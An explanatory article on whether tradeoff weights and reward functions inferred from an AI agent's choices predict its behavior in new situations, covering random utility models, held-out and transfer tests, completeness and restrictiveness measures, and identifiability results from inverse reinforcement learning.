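# Do tradeoff weights inferred from an AI's behavior predict its choices in new situations?

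## What tradeoff weights are and how a prediction from them is tested

A tradeoff weight is a number that expresses how much one objective counts in an agent's choices. Researchers estimate these weights by giving the agent many choices between options that differ in several respects and finding the numbers that best account for what it picked. The agent can be a commuter, a program that plays a video game, or a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A commuter who regularly pays extra for a faster train is trading money for time, even if they couldn't say how much an hour is worth to them. Similarly, a delivery robot trades time for safety if it regularly takes a longer route to avoid traffic.

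Economists developed the method to study human decisions, mainly about travel, and AI researchers have adopted much of it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", and asked which they preferred. From the answers, they calculated how many lives in one country a model would give up for one life in another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had language models diagnose patients or defer the decision, and inferred how much weight the models gave to a missed illness relative to a false alarm.

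Figures like these are interesting mostly for what they imply about choices nobody has observed yet. A good fit to past choices is weak evidence that the weights will predict new ones, because many sets of weights can fit the same data and any behavior fits some utility function. Testing the weights therefore requires using them to make a prediction that could turn out wrong.

### Weights and exchange rates

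The simplest account of a choice gives every option a score, its utility, by adding up the objectives, each multiplied by its weight:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ might be the minutes a route takes and x₂ its risk of collision. Less of each is better, so w₁ and w₂ are negative. A scalar utility description combines all objectives into one number in this way and treats the agent as maximizing that number.

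The x's in the weighted sum can be any function of the raw quantities, as Small and Verhoef (2007) point out in *The Economics of Urban Transportation*. A modeler can enter travel time squared, for example, or the fare divided by the traveler's wage. But a plain weighted sum of minutes and risk cannot describe some agents, such as one that accepts no added risk for any saving of time.

Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate, which is how much of one good the agent gives up for a unit of the other. Small and Verhoef consider these ratios to be often the most economically meaningful result of a fitted model. Public bodies use them too. Transport Scotland's *The Effects of Park and Ride Supply and Pricing on Public Transport* derives the value of travel time by dividing the coefficient on time by the coefficient on cost. In the medical tasks of Yamin and colleagues, the ratio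 is the weight on avoiding a missed illness divided by the weight on avoiding a false alarm.

Calculating an exchange rate takes an extra step when the options are sentences rather than measured quantities. Mazeika and colleagues first estimated a separate utility for each outcome of the form "N units of X". They then fitted a curve, U = a ln(N) + b, to each good X and calculated the quantities at which two goods had equal utility. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. That result depends partly on the choice of curve. Unless two goods have the same a, the exchange rate changes with the quantity, so a ten-to-one ratio for a single life need not hold for a thousand.

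### From utilities to choice probabilities

Neither people nor language models choose with perfect consistency. A random utility model allows for this by adding a random term to each option's utility, so that the better option wins more often but not always. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that a person draws a momentary value for each alternative and picks the higher. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, each option has a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ², and the chance of choosing A over B is

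P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. This is the Thurstonian rule.

The logit rule replaces the normal distribution with another bell-like one, the extreme-value distribution, which makes the arithmetic easier:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

Under the logit rule, two options with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and each additional unit of difference multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-utility option by about 2.72. The choice between the logit and probit rules rarely matters when there are only two options. Small and Verhoef report that the rules give virtually identical results once a modeler divides the logit weights by about 1.81 to put both on the same scale.

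Both rules depend on utility differences relative to the noise, so only ratios of weights are meaningful. Doubling the noise has exactly the same effect on the probabilities as halving every utility, and no amount of choice data can distinguish them. Yamin and colleagues follow the usual practice of fixing the noise at 1 and reporting ratios. The absolute size of the weights therefore reflects the consistency of the choices as much as concern for each factor. A weight of −0.5 on collision risk, for example, measures caution only in comparison with another weight. Hess and Train (2017) make the same point about people, who get smaller coefficients on everything in the model when their choices depend heavily on factors outside it.

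Part of the "noise" in a language model's choices can be systematic. Mazeika and colleagues asked the model about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. A model that always answered "A", whichever option that was, would therefore appear perfectly indifferent.

### A worked prediction

Suppose a delivery agent's past choices yield weights of −0.1 per minute of travel and −0.5 per percentage point of collision risk. The ratio is 5, so the agent gives up five minutes to remove one point of risk. It now faces two routes that it has not compared before:

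- The slow route takes 12 minutes and carries 1 point of risk. Its utility is −0.1 × 12 − 0.5 × 1 = −1.7.
- The fast route takes 4 minutes and carries 4 points of risk. Its utility is −0.1 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = −2.4.

The difference is 0.7 in favor of the slow route, so the logit rule gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)), or about 67%, that the agent chooses it. The Thurstonian rule, on a comparable scale, gives 65%. The exchange rate alone is enough to predict that the agent will favor the slow route, because that route takes 8 extra minutes and removes 3 points of risk, and the agent should accept up to 15 extra minutes for that reduction.

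One trip by the fast route would not refute this prediction, since the model gives that route about a one-in-three chance on each trip. If the model is right, a hundred independent trials would usually include between about 57 and 76 slow trips, so a count of 40 would mean that the prediction has failed. A count of 95 would be a milder failure, because the agent still leans the way the weights imply but is far more consistent than before. An agent with the same exchange rate and less noise would behave like that. Halving the noise would raise the predicted share of slow trips from 67% to 80%, and doubling it would lower the share to 59%.

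An experimenter can test whether the exchange rate itself still holds by lengthening the slow route. When the slow route takes 19 minutes, both routes have a utility of −2.4, so the agent should split its trips evenly, however noisy its choices are. At 30 minutes, it should take the slow route only 25% of the time. If it still takes the slow route on nearly every trip, it is using a different exchange rate or has a limit on risk that no weight can express.

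A prediction can also fail because the choice rule is wrong, even when the weights are right. The logit rule implies that the odds between two options stay the same when another becomes available. McFadden gives the example of a choice between a pony and a bicycle. Adding a second bicycle in a different color should leave the pony's share about the same, but the rule predicts that it will fall. Similarly, if the delivery agent gets a second slow route, identical except for the street name, the logit rule lowers the fast route's predicted share from 33% to 20%. An agent that regards the slow routes as interchangeable would still take the fast one a third of the time.

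### Six levels of test

A held-out test checks a fitted model on choices that were not used to fit it, while a measure of fit uses the same choices for both. Yamin and colleagues, for example, report how often an AI model's diagnosis matches the one implied by its fitted costs. According to their formulas, they calculate this score on the same cases they used to estimate the costs, so a high score shows that the costs describe those decisions well. They test prediction separately, by using costs fitted under one prompt to forecast the effect of changing the prompt.

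Held-out tests differ greatly in how far they move from the original choices. The six levels below run roughly from easy to hard.

| Level | What changes | The delivery agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unseen pairs of familiar options | Both options occur in the fitting data, but never against each other | Two known routes compete for the first time |
| 2. Unseen options | One or both options are absent from the fitting data | A new route of 9 minutes and 2 points of risk |
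| 3. New wording or format | The content stays the same and the presentation differs | Risk appears as "1 in 50" instead of 2% |
| 4. New task or environment | The same objectives compete in another setting | Hospital corridors replace city streets |
| 5. New kind of behavior | The agent does something other than choose between listed options | It advises a human driver, or sets its own speed |
| 6. Higher stakes | More depends on the choice | The risk is to pedestrians and no longer to parcels |

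Any such difference between the situations used to fit the weights and those met later is a distribution shift. A held-out test becomes a transfer test when it involves a new task, environment or kind of behavior and the weights are left unchanged. Refitting the weights in the new setting gives a second estimate to compare with the first, which is useful but doesn't test a prediction.

Unseen pairs are an easy test because a model can do well on them without capturing any tradeoffs. There is a close parallel in computational biology, where models predict which drug acts on which protein. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, tested a naive baseline, a simple predictor that a serious model should beat. It used only how often each drug or protein had appeared in a positive pair, yet it performed about as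 well as elaborate models on conventional test sets. When they balanced the test data so that each item appeared equally often in positive and negative pairs, the baseline fell close to chance, and the elaborate model they compared it with also declined sharply. The equivalent baseline for preferences is a rule that predicts the AI will choose whichever option has won more of its earlier comparisons. If a utility model only ties with this rule, its accuracy shows that some options are popular but does not establish a stable rate of exchange between goods.

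If a researcher has estimated one utility for each outcome, a new outcome has no utility. Weights on attributes solve this, since they give a utility to any route with a known duration and risk. Travel modelers have faced the same problem, because their models often include a constant for each mode of transport to absorb whatever the measured attributes miss. Small and Verhoef warn that these constants tend to reflect the particular sample, and that nobody can forecast a new mode without guessing its constant. Accuracy can also decline gradually as test cases share less with the training data. Protein researchers sort test pairs by whether both, one or neither of the proteins occurred in the training data, as *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* describes. In the comparison of five methods in *SPRINT*, performance was lower when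 one protein was new and lower still when both were.

The remaining levels rely more heavily on the assumption that one set of weights explains everything the agent does. To test wording and format, Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, the punctuation, the phrasing of the question and the labels on the options, and also placed the question inside long software logs. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, as a partial step toward testing a new kind of behavior. Predictions about higher stakes often apply the weights outside the range of choices they were inferred from. If the delivery agent's past routes all carried between 1 and 5 points of risk, then predicting that it would drive 200 extra minutes to remove 40 points assumes that the tradeoff stays linear beyond that range, which nobody has checked.

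The order is only a rough guide. A small change in wording may affect a language model's choices more than a change of task does, and many experiments change several things at once. In those experiments, a failed prediction shows that the weights did not carry over, but not which change was responsible.

### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of choices in which the agent took the option that the model rated more likely. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how confident each prediction was, so forecasts of 67% and 99% for the same option count equally. Even a perfect model of the delivery agent would score only 67% on the pair of routes above, because the agent chooses inconsistently. Accuracy also depends on which pairs the tester picks. The outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study include receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and almost any description of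 an AI's preferences would predict the choice between those two correctly.

Scoring only the most likely option can also distort totals. Hillel (2018) reviewed studies of how people choose between modes of travel and found that 53 of them (84%) used only measures of this kind. In one example, this reduced the predicted number of cyclists by a factor of 100, because cycling was rarely the most likely mode for any single trip.

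Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the agent took. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it the most. If the delivery agent takes the slow route 67% of the time, a forecast of 67% scores a log-loss of about 0.64, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69. A forecast of 99% scores 1.53, even though it has the same accuracy as the 67% forecast.

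Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 67% of the choices that a model forecasts at 67% should come out that way. Rank correlation compares two orderings, ignoring the distances between items, and runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. It suits tests on a new kind of behavior, where the outcome may be hours of effort or a rate of refusal and the fitted model gives no probability to check. It also remains usable when the agent's noise changes, which would distort log-loss and calibration even if every exchange rate stayed the same.

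### Keeping related choices together

All these measures are misleading if the data used for fitting include near-copies of the test choices. This is a form of data leakage. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. When they corrected for it in research on predicting civil wars, the supposed advantage of complex models over decades-old logistic regression largely disappeared.

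In travel surveys, a random split of trips can leak test answers into the training data. A person who cycles to work usually cycles home over the same distance, and the split will often put one leg in the training data and the other in the test data. A flexible model can then predict the test trip's mode by matching it to the other leg. *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers for mode-choice prediction* found that under such splits up to 96% of test trips had a matching trip, made by the same mode, in the training data. Lecture slides from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, compare six methods on a London dataset, using an error score on which lower is better. With randomly split trips, gradient-boosted trees looked like the best method, scoring 0.467 against 0.676 for logistic regression. On separate test data, without the leak, the trees scored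 0.730, worse than logistic regression at 0.693.

The remedy is to keep each group on one side of the split, which here means keeping all of a household's trips together. The field has been slow to adopt it. *A prediction and behavioural analysis of machine learning methods for modelling travel* (2023) still lists incorrect sampling of grouped data and a lack of external validation among the common faults of such comparisons.

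When a language model's choices are split into fitting and test data, a question and all its variants should stay on the same side. Variants include the same pair of options in reverse order, in translation, with new labels, or simply asked again. To test predictions about unseen options, every comparison that involves a held-out option has to stay out of the fitting data. If the fitting data include choices about 10 and 1,000 lives in some country, a correct prediction for 100 lives there is evidence about how value changes with the number of lives, but it is little evidence about how the agent would treat a country that is absent from the fitting data.

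## Why prediction of unseen choices is the test of a utility description

Utility descriptions need to be tested on held-out choices because, for any behavior, some utility function fits it perfectly. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* shows how to construct one. The construction starts from the agent's policy, the complete rule for what it does after any history of events. It assigns a utility of 1 to the action that the policy picks after each history and 0 to every other action. The agent then maximizes utility at every step, even if it is a robot that twitches at random.

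Suppose the delivery agent has made a hundred trips, 67 by the slow route and 33 by the fast one. A function that assigns 1 to whichever route the agent took on each trip fits all hundred, while the weights on time and risk match its choice on only 67. But the function doesn't predict trip 101, because an observer can assign the 1 to either route and still fit the first hundred trips equally well. Someone who knew the agent's whole policy could assign it correctly, but they would already know which route the agent was going to take.

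Shah argued against the idea that any sufficiently intelligent AI must pursue goals, and Grace (2021) disputes Shah's argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. This section uses the recipe only to show that a utility description can fit past choices perfectly without being able to predict new ones.

Requiring consistent choices doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the agent takes route A over B, B over C, and C over A, no ranking of the three routes fits its choices. But someone can still defend the utility description by treating "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes, which removes the cycle. The cycle counts against the description only if the researcher decided beforehand that A is the same option both times.

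### What a fixed exchange rate rules out

A utility description is informative only to the extent that it rules out behavior, and in simple cases we can count how much it rules out. For example, five routes, each faster and riskier than the one before, form ten pairs. An agent that always makes the same choice from a given pair could therefore show any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of choice. Shah's recipe fits all of them, while a model with a separate utility for each route fits only 120, the number of ways to rank five routes without ties.

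A single exchange rate between time and risk allows at most 11 patterns of choices across the ten pairs. Each pair has a break-even rate, which is the extra minutes of the safer route divided by the points of risk it removes. The agent takes the safer route if its own exchange rate is above the break-even rate and the faster route if it is below. As the agent's rate rises from zero, its choices switch from the faster route to the safer one, one pair at a time, which gives one pattern before the first switch and another after each of the ten switches.

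Because so few patterns remain, a few choices can be enough to forecast others. Ignoring noise, an agent that accepts 8 extra minutes to remove 3 points of risk has an exchange rate of at least about 2.7 minutes per point. If it refuses 24 extra minutes for the same reduction, its rate is at most 8. It should then accept 4 extra minutes to remove 2 points and refuse 20, but it could accept or refuse 10.

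These forecasts depend on fixed weights and a small number of objectives. If a second city has the same five routes, using one exchange rate for both cities still allows only 11 patterns across all twenty choices. Using a separate rate for each city allows 121, and the agent's choices in the first city then don't help predict its choices in the second. Adding objectives also allows more patterns. With four unrelated attributes and weights of either sign, a weighted sum can reproduce any of the 120 possible rankings of the five routes.

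### Completeness and the choice of baseline

A description can exclude a great deal and still be wrong, so it also has to predict well. Raw accuracy is hard to judge because some behavior is noisier than other behavior. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, deal with this by comparing a model's error with that of a naive baseline and with the lowest error anyone could achieve from the same information:

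completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

Suppose random guessing gets 50% of an agent's choices wrong, the agent's fitted weights get 20% wrong, and the best possible predictor gets 10% wrong. The weights' completeness is (50 − 20) / (50 − 10) = 0.75, so they capture three quarters of the possible improvement over random guessing.

To estimate the best achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table, which predicts the average past response to each situation. This method requires many observations of every situation. They had 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 students in Zurich, each valuation being the smallest sure payment that a student would accept in place of the lottery. Predicting each lottery's average payout, the baseline, gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes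 by their true probabilities, reduced this to 99.67. Prospect theory, in which people can also distort the probabilities, reduced it to 67.38. The lookup table's error was 65.58. Prospect theory was therefore 95% complete, meaning it achieved 95% of the lookup table's improvement over the baseline, and expected utility theory was 11% complete.

The score depends heavily on the baseline. In the example with the 20% error, suppose the agent takes the safer route three times out of four. Always predicting the safer route then gives an error of 25%, and against that baseline the completeness of the weights falls from 0.75 to 0.33. The right baseline depends on what a researcher wants to conclude:

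| Baseline | Its forecast for the delivery agent | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% for each route | The choices have some pattern |
| Popularity | The route that won more of its earlier comparisons | The routes' attributes carry extra information |
| Single objective | Always the safer route | The agent trades safety against time |
| Rule of thumb | The safer route, up to a fixed delay | The agent adjusts the delay it accepts to the risk it avoids |
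| Imitator | Whatever a flexible model trained on the same choices predicts | Weighted objectives generalize better than copying |

The choice of test cases also matters. Fudenberg and colleagues also studied how people play unfamiliar games. One theory was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another set, where one action was clearly best against an opponent who plays at random. All these tests used training and test data from the same domain. Fudenberg and colleagues left transfer between domains to future work, and economists have since compared how well their models and machine learning transfer.

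### Restrictiveness

High completeness can mean that a theory is right or that it is flexible enough to match almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, distinguish these cases by fitting the theory to sets of random answers that obey only a few basic rules, such as that a better lottery never gets a lower value. For each set, they divide the theory's error by the error of the naive baseline. The average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the theory can fit anything and 1 if it fits random answers no better than the baseline does.

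Prospect theory with three adjustable parameters had a restrictiveness of 0.29. On average it removed 71% of the baseline's error even when the answers were random, so the 95% it removed on the real data is less impressive than it looks. Expected utility was more restrictive, at 0.81, but its completeness was only 0.18 on the lotteries used here. A version of prospect theory that kept only the distortion of probabilities had a completeness of 0.91 and a restrictiveness of 0.49, which seems the best balance of the group.

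An older measure, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, is the share of possible data sets that a theory can explain exactly. A single exchange rate can explain about 1% of the possible patterns in the five-route example. This measure understates the flexibility of theories that come close to nearly every data set but match few exactly, so Fudenberg and colleagues measure approximate fit instead. They also found that the number of parameters is a poor guide to flexibility, because two theories with the same number can differ widely in restrictiveness.

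Testing on held-out data doesn't remove the need for this check. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest, tends to favor more flexible models as the data grow. This is a particular concern with language models because researchers can easily collect thousands of answers from them. A researcher can run the same check on an AI's weights by fitting them to random answers and measuring how much worse the fit becomes.

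Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, goes further by taking parameters from a range of values considered plausible in earlier research, without fitting any to the data under test. On lottery valuations, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted. Expected utility, which had much less completeness when fitted, kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people especially dislike results that fall short of their expectations, kept 3%. Prospect theory also became much more restrictive, because the plausible values exclude most of what its formula could otherwise describe.

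Fixing the values of tradeoff weights narrows their predictions in the same way. In the five-route example, an adjustable exchange rate allows up to 11 patterns of choice, but a known rate allows only one. A transfer test relies on that precision. Einsiedler also requires a theory's supporters to state in advance which situations it covers. Otherwise, they could dismiss any failed transfer of an AI's weights by saying the weights didn't cover that situation.

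### Attributing goals by their predictions

In philosophy, Dennett (1981) proposes a similar criterion for beliefs and desires in *True Believers*. He describes a strategy of treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behavior reliably and in detail.

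Dennett uses a lectern to show that a belief and a desire can fit a thing's behavior without helping to predict it. One could say that the lectern stays put because it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. But everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, and the belief and desire were chosen to fit. A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever happened has the same fault.

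The criterion doesn't specify which predictions count. The essay *grokking the intentional stance* notes that one could require predictions to hold in situations unlike those already observed. It adds that a model that generalizes this far must reflect what causes the behavior, and that this requires further assumptions about how the system works internally.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They measure how much better a utility function predicts an agent's decisions than random guessing does. The calculation runs as follows:

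1. For each level of success the agent could have at maximizing the utility, find the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this is the logit rule with an adjustable degree of consistency.
2. Pick the level at which this policy best predicts what the agent does.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the agent's actions, and subtract the same figure for a uniform guess.

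In the paper's example, a mouse moves toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction of its moves has an average log score of −0.50, and a coin flip has −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would get the maximum score of 0.69. The delivery agent, which takes the slow route 67% of the time, would score just under 0.06 on that one pair of routes.

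The score must also exclude the trivial utility function. One way is to score only utilities over results, such as where the mouse ends up, and not utilities over actions. If utilities over actions are allowed, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues expect little insight from measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces. Scores are also lower for easier goals. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, the score of an agent that pursued it perfectly went down, because more policies would have succeeded.

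The score is closer to a measure of fit, although it is defined in terms of prediction. The degree of consistency is fitted to the same behavior that the score evaluates, and so is the utility function when the goal is unknown. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score covers only the situations in which they observe the agent. They suggest that an agent's true goals may be the ones that still predict its behavior after a distribution shift, and leave that idea to future work.

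Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective, partly because goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that heads for cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. For forecasting, though, the ambiguity matters only when the candidate goals lead to different behavior, and an experiment can then tell them apart. For example, replacing the cheese with bread would help distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that is just hungry.

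### Rules of thumb and imitators

Tradeoff weights can predict an agent's choices well even if the agent doesn't weigh anything. Suppose the delivery agent always takes the safer route unless it is more than 15 minutes longer. When two routes differ by 3 points of risk, this rule picks the same route as an exchange rate of 5 minutes per point. A researcher who tested only such pairs could not tell the rule from the exchange rate, however many held-out choices there were.

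The rule and the exchange rate make different predictions when the difference in risk changes. If the safer route takes 10 extra minutes and reduces risk by only 1 point, the rule predicts the safer route and the exchange rate predicts the faster one. If it takes 20 extra minutes and reduces risk by 6 points, the predictions reverse. Choosing test cases where the two descriptions predict different choices is therefore more useful than adding cases where they predict the same one.

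A simple rule sometimes predicts choices better than a more complex theory. In their study of restrictiveness, Fudenberg and colleagues compared theories of how people play a new game. One theory assumes only that players respond, with some noise, to an opponent who picks at random. It predicted real play better than a theory with several levels of strategic reasoning, and it was more restrictive. If a rule of thumb outperforms a set of tradeoff weights on both measures, it makes sense to use the rule.

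An imitator, such as a neural network trained to copy the agent's choices, is harder to beat than the lookup table. Given enough data, it should also match or beat any utility model on familiar kinds of choice. Its predictions in a new setting depend on which regularities it happened to learn, whereas weights give a definite prediction wherever someone can measure the same objectives. The imitator might still predict better there, and only a test in the new setting can show whether it does.

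Dennett considers an extreme version of this rivalry, in which Martians predict human behavior from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and voice, all with the same effect on the market, and a description in terms of beliefs and desires captures what these movements have in common. Dennett also accepts that two different schemes of interpretation may predict behavior about equally well, in which case both patterns are real. So predictive success can justify using a utility description without showing that the agent calculates utilities.

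### Beliefs, abilities and weights tested together

A failed prediction has several possible causes. In the earlier example, the slow route has a utility of −1.7 and the fast one −2.4, assuming the agent knows that the fast route carries 4 points of risk. If it believes the risk is 2 points, the fast route's utility rises to −1.4 and the agent should take it about 57% of the time. An observer who overlooked the false belief would conclude that the agent had become less cautious. A map fault that made the slow route hard to find could have the same effect.

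This difficulty is inherent in Dennett's strategy, which attributes beliefs and desires together. It uses a system's desires to work out which facts the system should have learned, and its beliefs to work out which means it should want. Someone who is free to adjust both can make any set of weights fit the agent's behavior. If the agent takes an unexpected route, for example, they can keep the weights and suppose that the agent misjudged the risk.

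Lack of ability can similarly be mistaken for lack of interest. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Its wandering looks the same as that of a mouse with no interest in cheese. They note a partial remedy by Everitt and colleagues, who estimate an agent's abilities in controlled tests, calculate the best it could achieve with those abilities, and compare this with its actual performance. The adjustable consistency in MacDermott and colleagues' score helps less, because it allows for general sloppiness but not for a specific inability.

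Researchers also need to measure beliefs separately, as Yamin and colleagues did in their medical tasks. Or they can state the relevant facts in the question, although a language model may not accept them. Either way, they have to fix the method before seeing the choices. Then, if a prediction that combines the old weights with measured beliefs and known abilities fails, the failure can count against the weights.

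How much it matters why a forecast failed depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether an AI's priorities have changed needs to separate weights from beliefs. For someone who only wants to know what the AI will do next week, the forecast is wrong even if only a belief changed. Stable weights are of little use on their own for such forecasts if beliefs shift unpredictably.

### Context-dependent probabilities

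Some researchers think utilities are the wrong way to describe language models. Nottingham, in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, came to doubt them after a year of trying to extract them. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. On this view, a language model's state, including its prompt and the preceding text, determines how likely it is to produce each continuation, and its choices in different states may conflict. Nottingham borrows a distinction from Daniel Paleka between strong preferences, which survive reasonable changes of wording and context, and weak ones, which appear in averages over many trials but reverse under different conditions.

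Random utility models allow for randomness in choices, so randomness alone doesn't count against a utility description. Dependence on context is a more serious problem. Suppose the delivery agent is a language model that picks the slow route 95% of the time under one wording and 39% under another. If each wording is used half the time, it picks the slow route 67% of the time overall. Weights fitted to this mix would predict the overall share exactly but be off by 28 percentage points under each wording.

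Completeness can show this problem only if the benchmark takes the wording into account. The weights' completeness on this pair of routes is 1 against a lookup table that ignores wording, but about 0.23 against one with a separate entry for each wording, using log-loss and a coin-flip baseline. Fudenberg and colleagues warn more generally that completeness depends on the features a researcher chooses to include.

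Transition probabilities, however, can fit any behavior if every prompt is a separate state with its own probabilities, and they then can't predict the response to a prompt that nobody has tried. Prediction requires an assumption about which states are similar, and that assumption has to pass the same held-out tests as a fixed exchange rate. Nottingham suggests keeping a model's inputs within a tightly restricted space and expanding it very gradually, but each expansion still involves a guess about inputs outside the tested range.

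As a compromise, the weights could depend on a few measured features of the context, such as the language of the question or the role given to the model. The delivery agent would then have one exchange rate for each wording. This would fix the errors on the two known wordings but would not predict the agent's choices under a third.

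## When theory says inferred weights will carry over

Suppose the delivery agent has always taken the safer route, and that route has never added more than 3 minutes per point of risk removed. Any exchange rate above 3 minutes per point fits this record and will also predict the agent's choices in a held-out test on similar routes. For example, if the safer route in a new pair adds 2.5 minutes per point, rates of 4 and 40 both correctly predict that the agent will take it. Now suppose the agent moves to a city where the safer route adds 10 minutes per point. A rate of 4 predicts that it will take the faster route, while a rate of 40 predicts the safer one, and the record gives no reason to prefer either rate. Inferred weights can therefore predict every held-out choice correctly without showing what the agent will do after a distribution shift.

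A less consistent agent would reveal more about its exchange rate. Suppose its choices follow the logit rule with a weight of −0.1 per minute, and the safer route takes 3 extra minutes to remove one point of risk. The agent would take that route about 52% of the time if its exchange rate were 4 minutes per point, and about 98% of the time if it were 40. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that choices with logit noise carry information about the size of the differences between options, while perfectly consistent choices carry information only about how the options rank. But the extra information depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

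Most of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behavior of an agent that acts over many steps. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to maximize the total. When the reward is a weighted sum of measured features, its weights are the tradeoff weights. Transitions are the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and the discount factor, γ, determines how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. The theorems concern whether a reward function inferred under one set of transitions and one discount factor still predicts behavior under others.

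### Rewards that fit one environment and mislead in another

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the difficulty to potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the best behavior as it was:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. The function Φ can assign any number to each state. The agent gains Φ when it enters a state and loses the same amount, after discounting, when it leaves. These gains and losses cancel along every path, so paths from the same starting point keep their ranking.

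Suppose the delivery agent reaches a junction where the left turn leads to the customer and the right turn leads to a dead end. Its true reward is 10 for handing over the parcel. Without discounting, a shaped reward with Φ = 10 at the customer's door gives 10 for turning left and nothing for the handover. Both rewards total 10 for the left turn and 0 for the right, so observing the agent at this junction can't show which one it is following. Roadworks then swap the two roads, so the right turn leads to the customer. The agent should now turn right under the true reward, but under the shaped reward it should still turn left, into the dead end.

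The shaped reward fails because it rewards the turn itself. If it gave the 10 for arriving at the customer's door, whichever turn the agent took, it would still lead the agent to the customer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this second kind of shaping is harmless under any transitions, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Fu and colleagues show that a reward depending only on the current state also transfers to all transitions, if the agent's true reward has the same form and the original transitions meet a technical condition.

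Rewards that depend on the next state create a further ambiguity when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose 10% of trips by the fast route end in a collision, with a true reward of −100, and the rest end safely, with a true reward of 0. The average is −10. A reward of +80 for a collision and −20 for a safe arrival also averages −10, so it implies the same behavior. But in a city where half the trips end in a collision, the true rewards average −50 and the alternative rewards average +30. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transitions of two environments differ, one can choose any average rewards for the second environment and find a reward function that produces them while fitting the first perfectly.

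Skalse and Abate show that no standard method can guarantee transfer after even a tiny change in the transitions or the discount factor. At the junction, suppose a reward function gives −900 for turning left and 1,010 for the handover. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left has a value of −900 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 9, the same as under the true reward. With a discount factor of 0.89, the value drops to −1.1, so under this reward function the agent should prefer the dead end, although turning left still has a value of 8.9 under the true reward.

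This example needs two enormous rewards that almost cancel, and a researcher can exclude such cases by limiting the size of the rewards or allowing only a few named features. For instance, if a collision must have the same weight on every route, observing routes with different collision rates soon rules out the +80. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions can restore transfer in some cases, but only if the agent's true reward also satisfies them. The reward needs no restrictions when only the agent's starting point changes. Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this change does not alter which policies are best, so a reward that is right for one starting point is right for all of them.

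### When two environments are enough for a third

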